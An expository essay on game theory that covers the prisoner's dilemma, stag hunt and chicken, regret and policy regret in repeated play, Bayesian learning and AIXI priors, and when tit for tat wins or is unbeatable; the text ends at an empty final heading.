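# Strategies and sub-goals that carry over between games and between goals

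## Games, goals and strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with a 1944 book, and economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers have since applied it to subjects as varied as tariff disputes and fights between animals. Much of that work studies one game at a time and holds the players' goals fixed. It is less settled how far the results still apply when the game or the goals change. A rule like "cooperate with those who cooperate" might be sound in general, or only in the setting where it was tested. Agents with quite different goals might still have reason to pursue the same sub-goals, which might bring them into conflict or give them grounds to cooperate.

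The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes decision theory, which treats outcomes as moves of nature, from game theory, in which each player has to work out how the others will reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a river crossing. A traveller choosing between a safe bridge a day's walk away and a nearby one where falling rocks kill one person in ten only has to weigh the risk against the walk. The choice becomes a game if a gunman on the far bank is trying to guess which bridge the traveller will take. With three equally safe bridges, the traveller does best to choose by rolling a die, which gives a two-in-three chance of escape whatever the gunman does.

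A game is a situation in which each player's result depends on what all the players do. A list of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs is enough to describe a game. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome meets a player's final goals, which are the things the player wants for their own sake. A sub-goal is something a player wants only because it helps with a final goal. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation that can arise in the game, and it may include random choices.

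### Three payoff tables

Three small games appear often in the literature on cooperation. Each has two players, two actions ("cooperate" and "defect") and four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma** (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0)

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
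|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who can each confess (defect) or keep silent (cooperate). The payoffs used here come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points rather than 3. If the other defects, it earns 1 rather than 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it does better than cooperation whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) from which no player gains by changing alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997)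 points out, the argument for defecting requires a player to know only his or her own payoffs, not the other player's.

**Stag hunt** (R=4, T=3, P=2, S=0)

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two hunters can bring down a stag together (cooperate), or either can go off alone after a hare (defect). Each does best by matching the other's choice, so neither action is dominant and there are two equilibria. Both hunters prefer the one with the stag. If p is the chance that the other hunter cooperates, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so stag is better only when p is above two-thirds. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the odds at even, hunts hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant" for this reason. The general condition is T + P > R + S,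 which holds here because 5 > 4.

**Chicken** (T=5, R=3, S=1, P=0)

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers head straight for each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other always drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each swerves with probability one-third. With these payoffs, two players who took turns swerving would average 3 each, the same as if both always cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, taking turns averages only 2.5.

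### Payoffs already contain the goals

The payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't assume that the players are selfish people. Consider an agent that wants only to have as much copper wire as possible. It owns a hillside with enough ore for one tonne of wire, or room for three orchards. Its neighbour wants only orchards, and owns a mine that would yield three tonnes of wire but has room for just one orchard. Each agent can hand its land over or keep it, and neither can make the other honour a promise.

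If both agents hand over their land, the wire agent gets 3 tonnes and the orchard agent gets 3 orchards (R). If both keep their land, they get 1 of each (P). An agent that keeps its own land and receives the other's gets 4 (T), and one that hands over its land and receives none gets 0 (S). Each agent therefore ranks its own outcomes in the order T, R, P, S. Keeping yields one extra unit whatever the neighbour does, so both keep. The agents have no goal in common, but the same reasoning applies to both. The arithmetic follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two people each hold a coloured cap worth V to its owner and would value the other's cap at k times as much. This gives T = V + kV, R = kV, P = V and S = 0, for any k above 1.

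This result depends only on how each player ranks their own payoffs, so there is no need to compare the value of a tonne of wire with that of an orchard. Axelrod makes the same point with a journalist who gets inside stories and a bureaucrat who gets favourable coverage. Kindness alone does not remove the dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two saints each want to feed starving children, one in Calcutta and one in Bogotá. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's, and least if each nominates her own. Each saint does better for her own children by naming her own city, whatever the other does, but if both do so, the children of both cities get less than if each saint had named the other's city.

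Some economists go further and define payoffs by behaviour. For those who follow Paul Samuelson, utility is whatever an agent's choices show it to be maximizing, which makes "agents maximize utility" true by definition. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) argues that choices cannot define payoffs in a game. One reason to be wary is that a player chooses only a row of the payoff table, and the outcome also depends on what the other player does. Someone who defects once may have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, or may have the payoffs of a stag hunt and doubt that the partner will cooperate. It seems safer to let payoffs describe what a player wants, and then work out what the player should do.

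### When a change of payoffs changes the game

The payoffs stand for goals, so it matters which changes to them are harmless. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not affect the game strategically. If the game is played only once, adding an amount that depends only on the other player's move is also harmless, because it raises both of the player's options equally. Tewolde (2021) proved in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* that any rule that converts payoffs cell by cell and player by player, and leaves the equilibria of every possible game unchanged, must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add constants that depend only on what the others do.

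The theorem covers payoff changes that work for every game, but a particular game may tolerate many others. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains the best choice under any change that keeps the order T, R, P, S. The stag hunt is more sensitive. Raising R from 4 to 10 keeps the same order, but for cooperation to be worthwhile, a hunter now needs only a 2/9 chance that the other will cooperate, down from 2/3.

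Two games with the same one-shot equilibria can also differ when they are repeated. Adding 4 to a player's payoff whenever the other defects turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game with T=5, R=3, P=5, S=4. Best replies don't change, and defection is still dominant. But mutual defection now gives each player 5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so the dilemma is gone. In repeated play, a threat to defect would not deter the other player, who would gain from it. The safe change for repeated games is to multiply all payoffs by a positive number and add a single constant across the whole table.

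Caring about the other player can be harmful. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma adds a times the other's payoff to their own, where a is some weight.

| Weight a | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | chicken |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | cooperation is dominant |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | one gains only what the other loses |

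If each player gives the other's payoff a positive weight below one-quarter, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between one-quarter and two-thirds it is chicken, in which each player would cooperate if the other defected but would rather defect while the other cooperates. Cooperation becomes dominant only above two-thirds. With a weight of −1, players care only about being ahead, and Axelrod notes that the game then becomes zero-sum, with constant defection as the dominant strategy even when play repeats.

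The wire and orchard agents skip the middle stage. If the wire agent hands over the hillside, it loses one tonne of wire and its neighbour gains three orchards, so it should do this if it values each of the neighbour's extra orchards at more than a third of a tonne. That condition requires a rate of exchange between wire and orchards, which the original dilemma did not. An agent that values its neighbour's orchards is also a different agent playing a different game, so showing that the two would cooperate if they cared about each other leaves open what they should do in the original game.

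### Conditional strategies and repeated play

A conditional strategy is one whose actions depend on what the other player has done, or on what kind of player the other is. In a single game with simultaneous moves, there is no earlier move to react to. If one player moves first, the second has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first move, or reverse it. If the first player is certain that the second will copy, the first should cooperate, which earns 3 rather than 1. But once the first player has cooperated, the second gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by copying, so a first player who foresees this defects. The second player's willingness to reciprocate is therefore not enough for cooperation unless something commits them to doing it.

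Repeating a game can change which strategies make sense. In Flood and Dresher's experiment, two colleagues played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times and did not settle into steady defection. John Nash commented that this was no evidence against defecting in a single play. A hundred rounds make one long game with strategies of its own. If the players know which round is the last, they can still reason their way to defecting throughout. They have no future cooperation to protect in round 100, so they defect. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. If they don't know which round is the last, defecting in one round can reduce their payoffs in later rounds.

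The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next round relative to the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the players never meet again. With δ = 0.9, one point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. The strategy tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 14, while a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, for a total of 30.

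### What can change, and what counts as good

Goals can change while the game stays the same. For example, if the wire and orchard agents' payoffs match, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect which choices are best, the same advice applies to both agents.

An agent can have the same goal in different surroundings. An agent that wants copper wire may be alone beside a seam of ore, in a busy market, or among armed rivals. Its best plan will differ from place to place, but some sub-goals, such as holding on to resources, may help in most of them.

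The same strategy can be used in different games. Tit for tat refers only to cooperating and defecting, so anyone can play it in a game whose two actions have those names, but it may not work as well in one game as in another. Against a player who is going to defect again, answering with defection raises one's payoff for that round from 0 to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0 to 2 in the stag hunt, but lowers it from 1 to 0 in chicken.

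An argument that settles one of these matters can leave the other two wide open. There is a further source of confusion in the word "good", which has at least five meanings when people apply it to a strategy:

- **Dominant:** it does better than every alternative, whatever the others do.
- **Best reply:** no alternative does better against the strategies the others are in fact using.
- **Good on average:** it has a high mean payoff over the range of opponents a player is likely to meet.
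- **Unbeatable:** it never ends up with less than its opponent in the same match.
- **Low regret:** looking back, no single fixed action would have done much better against the moves the others made.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy can outscore its opponent and still earn less than it could have. No opponent can finish ahead of constant defection, which beats tit for tat by 14 to 9 at δ = 0.9, but steady cooperation with tit for tat would have earned 30. Tit for tat won Axelrod's computer tournaments on total score, yet García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that it never wins a pairing, because it never defects more often than its opponent, and that a tournament set up differently could have had another winner.

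## Why no strategy is best in every environment, and what can be guaranteed instead

Defection is dominant in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod proved in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that when the game is repeated and the discount factor is high enough, no strategy is best against every strategy the other player might use.

### Two opponents

Two opponents are enough to prove this. Both cooperate in round one, and from then on each acts only on the player's first move. Opponent A cooperates forever if that move was cooperation and defects forever if it was defection. Opponent B does the reverse. Nothing the player does after round one affects either of them, so the player should defect from round two onwards, and only the opening move is in question. With δ = 0.9, the discounted totals are:

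| Opening move | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 14 | 50 |

No strategy is best against both opponents, because the best opening is cooperation against A and defection against B, and the player can't tell them apart before the first move. Tossing a coin earns 31 on average against either opponent, well short of the best in both cases. The proof works for any δ above one-third, because cooperation is then the better opening against A, and defection is always the better opening against B.

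Axelrod's proof used a less contrived pair of opponents. One always defects. The other, called grim trigger, cooperates until the player defects and then defects forever. Constant defection is the best reply to the first, while never defecting is the best reply to grim trigger if δ is above one-half. But a player can do well against both with tit for tat, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 against the constant defector and the maximum of 30 against grim trigger. Having no best strategy leads to large losses only when the player can't undo an early mistake, as with A and B.

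### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search algorithm is best even on average across all possible problems. In their setting, each point in a finite set has a value from a finite list. An algorithm looks up one new point at a time and can use the values found so far to pick the next. If every possible assignment of values to points has equal weight, any two algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of values. Hill climbing is then no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or picking points at random.

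For example, suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it holds a coin in four of them. In two of the other four, the second box opened holds a coin, and in one of the remaining two, the third does. The order of search doesn't change these figures, because when all eight arrangements have equal weight, the contents of an open box are no evidence about the closed ones.

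The result also holds for some unequal weightings, such as when each point's cost is an independent draw from the same distribution. It can fail when some costs are evidence about others, as they usually are in real environments. Neighbouring places on a map tend to have similar heights, and someone who kept an agreement last week is more likely than a stranger to keep one today. Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces a flat distribution of problems, but add that knowing a problem has *some* structure doesn't help to choose an algorithm. The algorithms still perform equally when averaged over all possible structures, so the user has to know which structure is present. Hill climbing, for example, suits landscapes where neighbours are alike but would do badly where high and low points alternate.

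The theorem does not carry over unchanged to games, because a player usually knows the payoffs. If every possible strategy for the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is equally likely, the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the next round, whatever has happened before. Defecting then earns 3 points a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so constant defection is best on average. Under the same assumption, hunting hare is best on average in the stag hunt and driving straight on is best in chicken, each earning 2.5 points a round against 2 for the alternative.

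This is bad advice for most settings because it comes from weighting all strategies equally. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that the other player never reciprocates, since a cooperative move has no effect on the reply when averaged over all strategies. Any claim that a strategy does well on average must be based on a realistic population of opponents. In Axelrod's tournaments, that population was the set of strategies the entrants submitted.

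### Regret

Another approach is to make no assumptions about the opponent and lower the standard of comparison instead. Regret is the amount that the best single action would have earned against the moves the others actually made, minus what the player earned. If the player's move in round t is aₜ, the other's is bₜ, and u is the player's payoff, then

regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

An algorithm called multiplicative weights keeps this number small. Suppose there are N actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the player can work out after each round what every action would have earned.

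1. Give each action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that action earned or would have earned, and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

An action that consistently does better than the others soon has nearly all the weight, but no weight ever falls to zero. The random choice also stops an opponent from exploiting a predictable next move.

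The proof uses the sum of the weights, which starts at N. If the best action would have earned G over T rounds, its weight ends at e^(ηG), so the final sum is at least that large. In each round the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8), where p is the player's expected payoff in that round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expected regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. This bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2).

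With two actions, that is about 6 after 100 rounds and 59 after 10,000, so the average regret per round falls from 0.06 to 0.006. The proof makes no assumptions about the opponent. A player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action can use a related algorithm called EXP3. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound of √(7TN ln N) for EXP3, which is larger but also grows only with the square root of T.

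In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, multiplicative weights leads to defection. Defection is dominant in each single round, so its weight pulls ahead every time. The algorithm ends up defecting almost always, even against tit for tat. Over 100 undiscounted rounds with tit for tat, the two constant policies compare as follows:

| Player's policy | Points earned | Best fixed action against tit for tat's actual moves | Regret | Policy regret |
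|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | Defect: 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | Defect: 500 | 200 | 0 |

Against the constant defector, tit for tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Cooperating against those moves would have earned just 3 points, so the defector has no regret. The constant cooperator earns nearly three times as much as the defector but has a regret of 200, because defecting against tit for tat's 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500.

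Arora and colleagues trace this to an impossible comparison, in which the player makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. An algorithm could lower its regret by finding an action that provokes the opponent into making every option equally bad. Its results would be dreadful, but no fixed action would have done better against those same opponent moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise treats ordinary regret as meaningful only against opponents whose moves don't depend on the player's.

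### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues suggest comparing the player's result with what a fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. They call the difference policy regret. The last column of the table shows that policy regret ranks the two policies correctly. The standard is still modest because it includes only constant actions. It leaves out, for example, cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which would have earned 302.

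Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues have a method that works if the opponent responds only to the player's last few actions (bounded memory). The player divides the match into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and feeds the block's average payoff to an ordinary low-regret algorithm as if it came from a single round. The previous block affects the opponent's responses only in the first few rounds of the new one, so the average mostly reflects how the opponent responds to a player who keeps repeating the same action.

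Tit for tat's move depends only on its opponent's previous move. Over a block of ten rounds against it, cooperating earns 27 points if the previous block was defection, while defecting earns 10. If the previous block was cooperation, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. Cooperation therefore earns more in both cases, although it always earned less when the algorithm compared single rounds.

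With longer blocks, the learner can assess each action more accurately but has fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, the best block length is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). This is worse than √T, but the regret per round still shrinks towards zero as T grows.

If the opponent's memory has no limit, no method can guarantee this. For any player whose first action is y with probability p, there is an opponent who punishes the player in every later round if the first action was y, and never otherwise. The player loses about pT on average, while playing any other action in every round would have lost nothing. With two actions, one of them has a probability of at least one-half of being played first, so some opponent can always make the player lose about half of everything at stake. This is the same argument as with opponents A and B. The player's ordinary regret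 against such an opponent is zero.

Grim trigger, which defects forever once its opponent defects, is a more familiar case. A player who opens with a defection to see what happens earns at most 104 points in 100 rounds, where steady cooperation would have earned 300. The block method sets off this retaliation because it learns about defection by trying it. Some algorithms, such as S++, choose among whole strategies rather than single actions, but trying one can also set off permanent retaliation. To do well against grim trigger, a player needs some reason to expect the retaliation before testing for it.

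### Learning to predict the other player

Prior beliefs could supply that reason. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the other might be using, updates these probabilities after every round, and plays a best reply to the current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players end up close to an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) summarises this condition as a requirement that each player's starting beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use.

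This is demanding because the other player's strategy is also a best reply to beliefs, so the set of strategies that players consider possible must contain the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Once anyone has defected, a player who believes the other's strategy is in the set expects endless defection. The best reply is to defect forever too, which is also in the set.

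This no longer holds if tit for tat is added to the set. A player who has already defected might then do well to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the set defects first and then offers to cooperate again. Even without tit for tat, the equilibrium may be a poor one. Depending on their initial beliefs, the two players either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever.

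John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. His result is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players' moves were predictable and each had learned to predict the other, one would always match and the other would always mismatch. They can't both succeed. As Wyeth and colleagues state the theorem, no set of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

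- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, whose moves the randomising strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

In this form, the theorem covers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player can secure less by moving first than by moving second. It applies to matching pennies but not to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant. It also doesn't apply to the stag hunt and chicken from the previous section, because a player can secure the same amount in either order (2 in the stag hunt and 1 in chicken). The obstacle is greatest where being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage, which is not usually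 the case when two players are looking for a way to cooperate.

Players who reason about each other's reasoning face a further problem, which *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes in terms of computer programs. If program A tries to predict program B by running it, and B does the same with A, neither will finish. No program can predict every program, because it could then predict itself and do the opposite.

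A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this by randomising. A program can query it about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

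Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy, together with best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the set. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this set because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart. No program can compute the oracle outright; it can only produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, with no sign of when it has done so. The construction proves that the grain of truth condition can be met in principle, but gives no practical way to meet it.

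Even a grain of truth may not be enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In a matching pennies example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two-thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each starts out nearly certain that changing its behaviour would mean a payoff of zero forever, so neither ever tries.

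The remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time, the player draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This eventually tests enough of the alternatives. If all players do it, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in any computable game, including games the players didn't know at the start.

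According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not correctly prove the case that Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about. They prove that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players who allow for every strategy in the set come close to an equilibrium without forced exploration and without needing to know that the others are Bayesian. They also extend the method to players with different sets of actions.

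One remaining assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for humans, but suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

These theorems treat a player as successful if its strategy is nearly a best reply from the present moment on, given everything that has already happened. A player who provokes grim trigger in round one and defects from then on meets this standard, because defecting is by then the best reply. The player's policy regret, however, would include the payoff lost when cooperation ended.

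### Universal agents and their priors

In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the Bayesian approach to every computable environment with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives each environment some probability, and more to those that a shorter program can describe. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI seems the strongest candidate for an agent that does well in every environment.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction, where changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that has to act. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.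 They then give this environment a very high initial probability and divide the rest among all the others. Every computable environment still has some probability, so the beliefs still count as universal.

An obedient agent never finds out whether the threat is real, because the punishing environment looks the same as a normal one as long as the agent obeys. If the weight of the punishing environment relative to the rest is 1 to ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.05, it would keep following a policy worth 0.06 even if a policy worth 1 were available.

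Leike and Hutter also found a language that makes an agent with a fixed lifespan indifferent between all policies, by scrambling the agent's actions so thoroughly that rewards no longer depend on them. They concede that this language is unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifespan.

These constructions undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim relies on a measure of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg, an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under some other priors, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and for any computable policy there is a prior under which it scores close to the maximum.

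Pareto optimality is no more informative. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that *every* policy meets this standard when the environments include all computable ones. This is because, as with opponents A and B, some environment will reward one choice forever and punish the other where two policies first differ.

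There is not yet an accepted way to say which languages are sensible, which a defender of AIXI would need in order to rule out such priors as artificial. Hutter had already shown in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent can always learn to do as well as one that knows its environment from the start. Fear of permanent punishment is also sometimes justified, since an opponent playing grim trigger does punish permanently.

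*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends the usual remedy, exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. Exploring lets an agent discover that a threat is empty, but it also exposes the agent to harm if the threat is real. The risk is smaller where mistakes are reversible. Daniil Ryabko and Hutter proved in 2008 that an agent can eventually learn to act well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. Arora and colleagues liken this condition to their own requirement that the opponent's memory be bounded.

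## Tit for tat and similar rules when the payoffs change

Most of the evidence that tit for tat works well comes from one payoff table, the prisoner's dilemma with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Some of tit for tat's properties hold in every symmetric game with two actions, but others depend on those four payoffs or on who else is playing.

### Axelrod's tournaments

For his first tournament, Axelrod collected 14 programs from researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest total score, averaging 504 points per match. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants had seen the first results and didn't know how long each match would last. Axelrod attributed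 tit for tat's success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and easy for other players to understand.

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, kept the scores from the first tournament but changed the format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of the tournaments, while a program labelled T&C won 30.0%.

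The scores suggest why. Against tit for tat, T&C earned 600 points to tit for tat's 595, which are the totals if both cooperate for 198 rounds and T&C then defects in the last two. Finals between mostly cooperative programs were decided by margins this small, and in one example all three finalists were within a point of each other. Defecting at the end requires knowing which round is the last, so it would not have worked in the second tournament. The re-run shows that the format mattered in 1980, but it is weaker evidence against tit for tat in matches of unknown length.

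Rapoport and colleagues also object that the order of the top eight programs depended largely on how each did against two "kingmakers" lower down the table. If Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points, tit for tat would have come last, because it won none. They also suspect it would lose under harsher payoffs, such as T=200, R=1, P=−1 and S=−200, where one defection wipes out the gains from 200 rounds of cooperation. They did not test this, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoff tables produced different winners.

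In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the original programs from that tournament against each other 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which is similar to tit for tat but more elaborate, won 31%, so a different program could easily have won Axelrod's tournament with different random numbers.

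The opponents suited tit for tat. Many entrants had designed their programs to get along with it, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. Knight and colleagues found that adding up to four newer strategies seldom dislodged it. When they added all 209 strategies from a modern software library, the best original program, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the top 16 had been trained by computer rather than designed by people. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the settings.

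### Where no opponent can beat tit for tat by much

A theorem can cover every possible opponent, including one who knows exactly what tit for tat will do next. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved one for symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same actions and the same payoff function. Write u(x, y) for the payoff from playing x against y. The lead a player gains in one round is then

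d(x, y) = u(x, y) − u(y, x).

They call tit for tat "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent's total lead can exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. They prove that this is true if and only if the game is an exact potential game.

An exact potential game has a single function Φ(x, y) such that whenever one player changes action and the other doesn't, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. The prisoner's dilemma has such a function, which is 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if only one defects, and 3 if both do. Defecting on a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 and Φ from 0 to 2. Defecting on a defector raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and Φ from 2 to 3.

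For symmetric games there is an equivalent condition that is easier to use. Every action x must have a number f(x) such that

d(x, y) = f(x) − f(y).

Now suppose the opponent plays x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and tit for tat opens with y₁. From round two onwards, tit for tat plays the opponent's previous move, so the opponent's total lead is

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁).

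Everything in the middle cancels. What remains is d(xₙ, y₁), the lead from a single round, however long the match has lasted.

The converse holds because an opponent can cycle through any three actions a, b and c. After the first round, each cycle adds d(b, a) + d(c, b) + d(a, c) to the opponent's lead. If this sum is positive, the lead grows without limit. If it is negative, the opponent can reverse the cycle to make it positive. Tit for tat can therefore be essentially unbeatable only if the sum is zero for every three actions. In that case, defining f(x) as d(x, r) for any fixed action r gives d(x, y) = f(x) − f(y), which is the condition for a potential game.

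The condition always holds in games with only two actions, because f(cooperate) can be set to 0 and f(defect) to T − S. With the payoffs given earlier, an opponent can therefore finish at most 5 points ahead of tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt and 4 in chicken. The opponent gains a lead only by defecting while tit for tat cooperates. Before it can do that again, it must cooperate while tit for tat defects, which erases the lead.

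Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, then f(paper) − f(rock), f(scissors) − f(paper) and f(rock) − f(scissors) would each have to equal 2, but the three differences always add up to 0. An opponent who has just played rock knows that tit for tat will play rock next, so the opponent plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and wins every round. Choosing at random would break even on average.

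Many games with more than two actions satisfy the condition. In a typical public goods game, for example, both players receive the same benefit from the total contributed, and each pays for their own contribution. Subtracting one payoff from the other therefore leaves only the difference in costs. Duersch and colleagues also list a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and demand is linear, and some games about sharing a common resource. They prove the same guarantee for a family of related rules, including one that copies the opponent only after the opponent has done better. That rule is also safe in some games where tit for tat is not.

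The theorem compares the two players' payoffs, which makes little sense if one wants copper wire and the other wants orchards. A version for games with two actions avoids this comparison. It shows that a tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation gets the S outcome at most once more than the T outcome. The player can be sure of this without knowing what the other player wants.

### Unbeatable strategies can earn very little

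Constant defection is also unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, so the guarantee alone is weak evidence that a strategy is good. In chicken, tit for tat can score very badly and still meet the guarantee. Against a driver who never swerves, tit for tat swerves once and then drives straight on in every later round. After 100 rounds it has 1 point and the opponent has 5. A player who swerved every time would have earned 100 points, though the opponent would have earned 500.

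In chicken, retaliating lowers the tit-for-tat player's score by a point each round. It might still be worthwhile if it persuades the opponent to start swerving, but that depends on the opponent, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Equal payoffs and extortion

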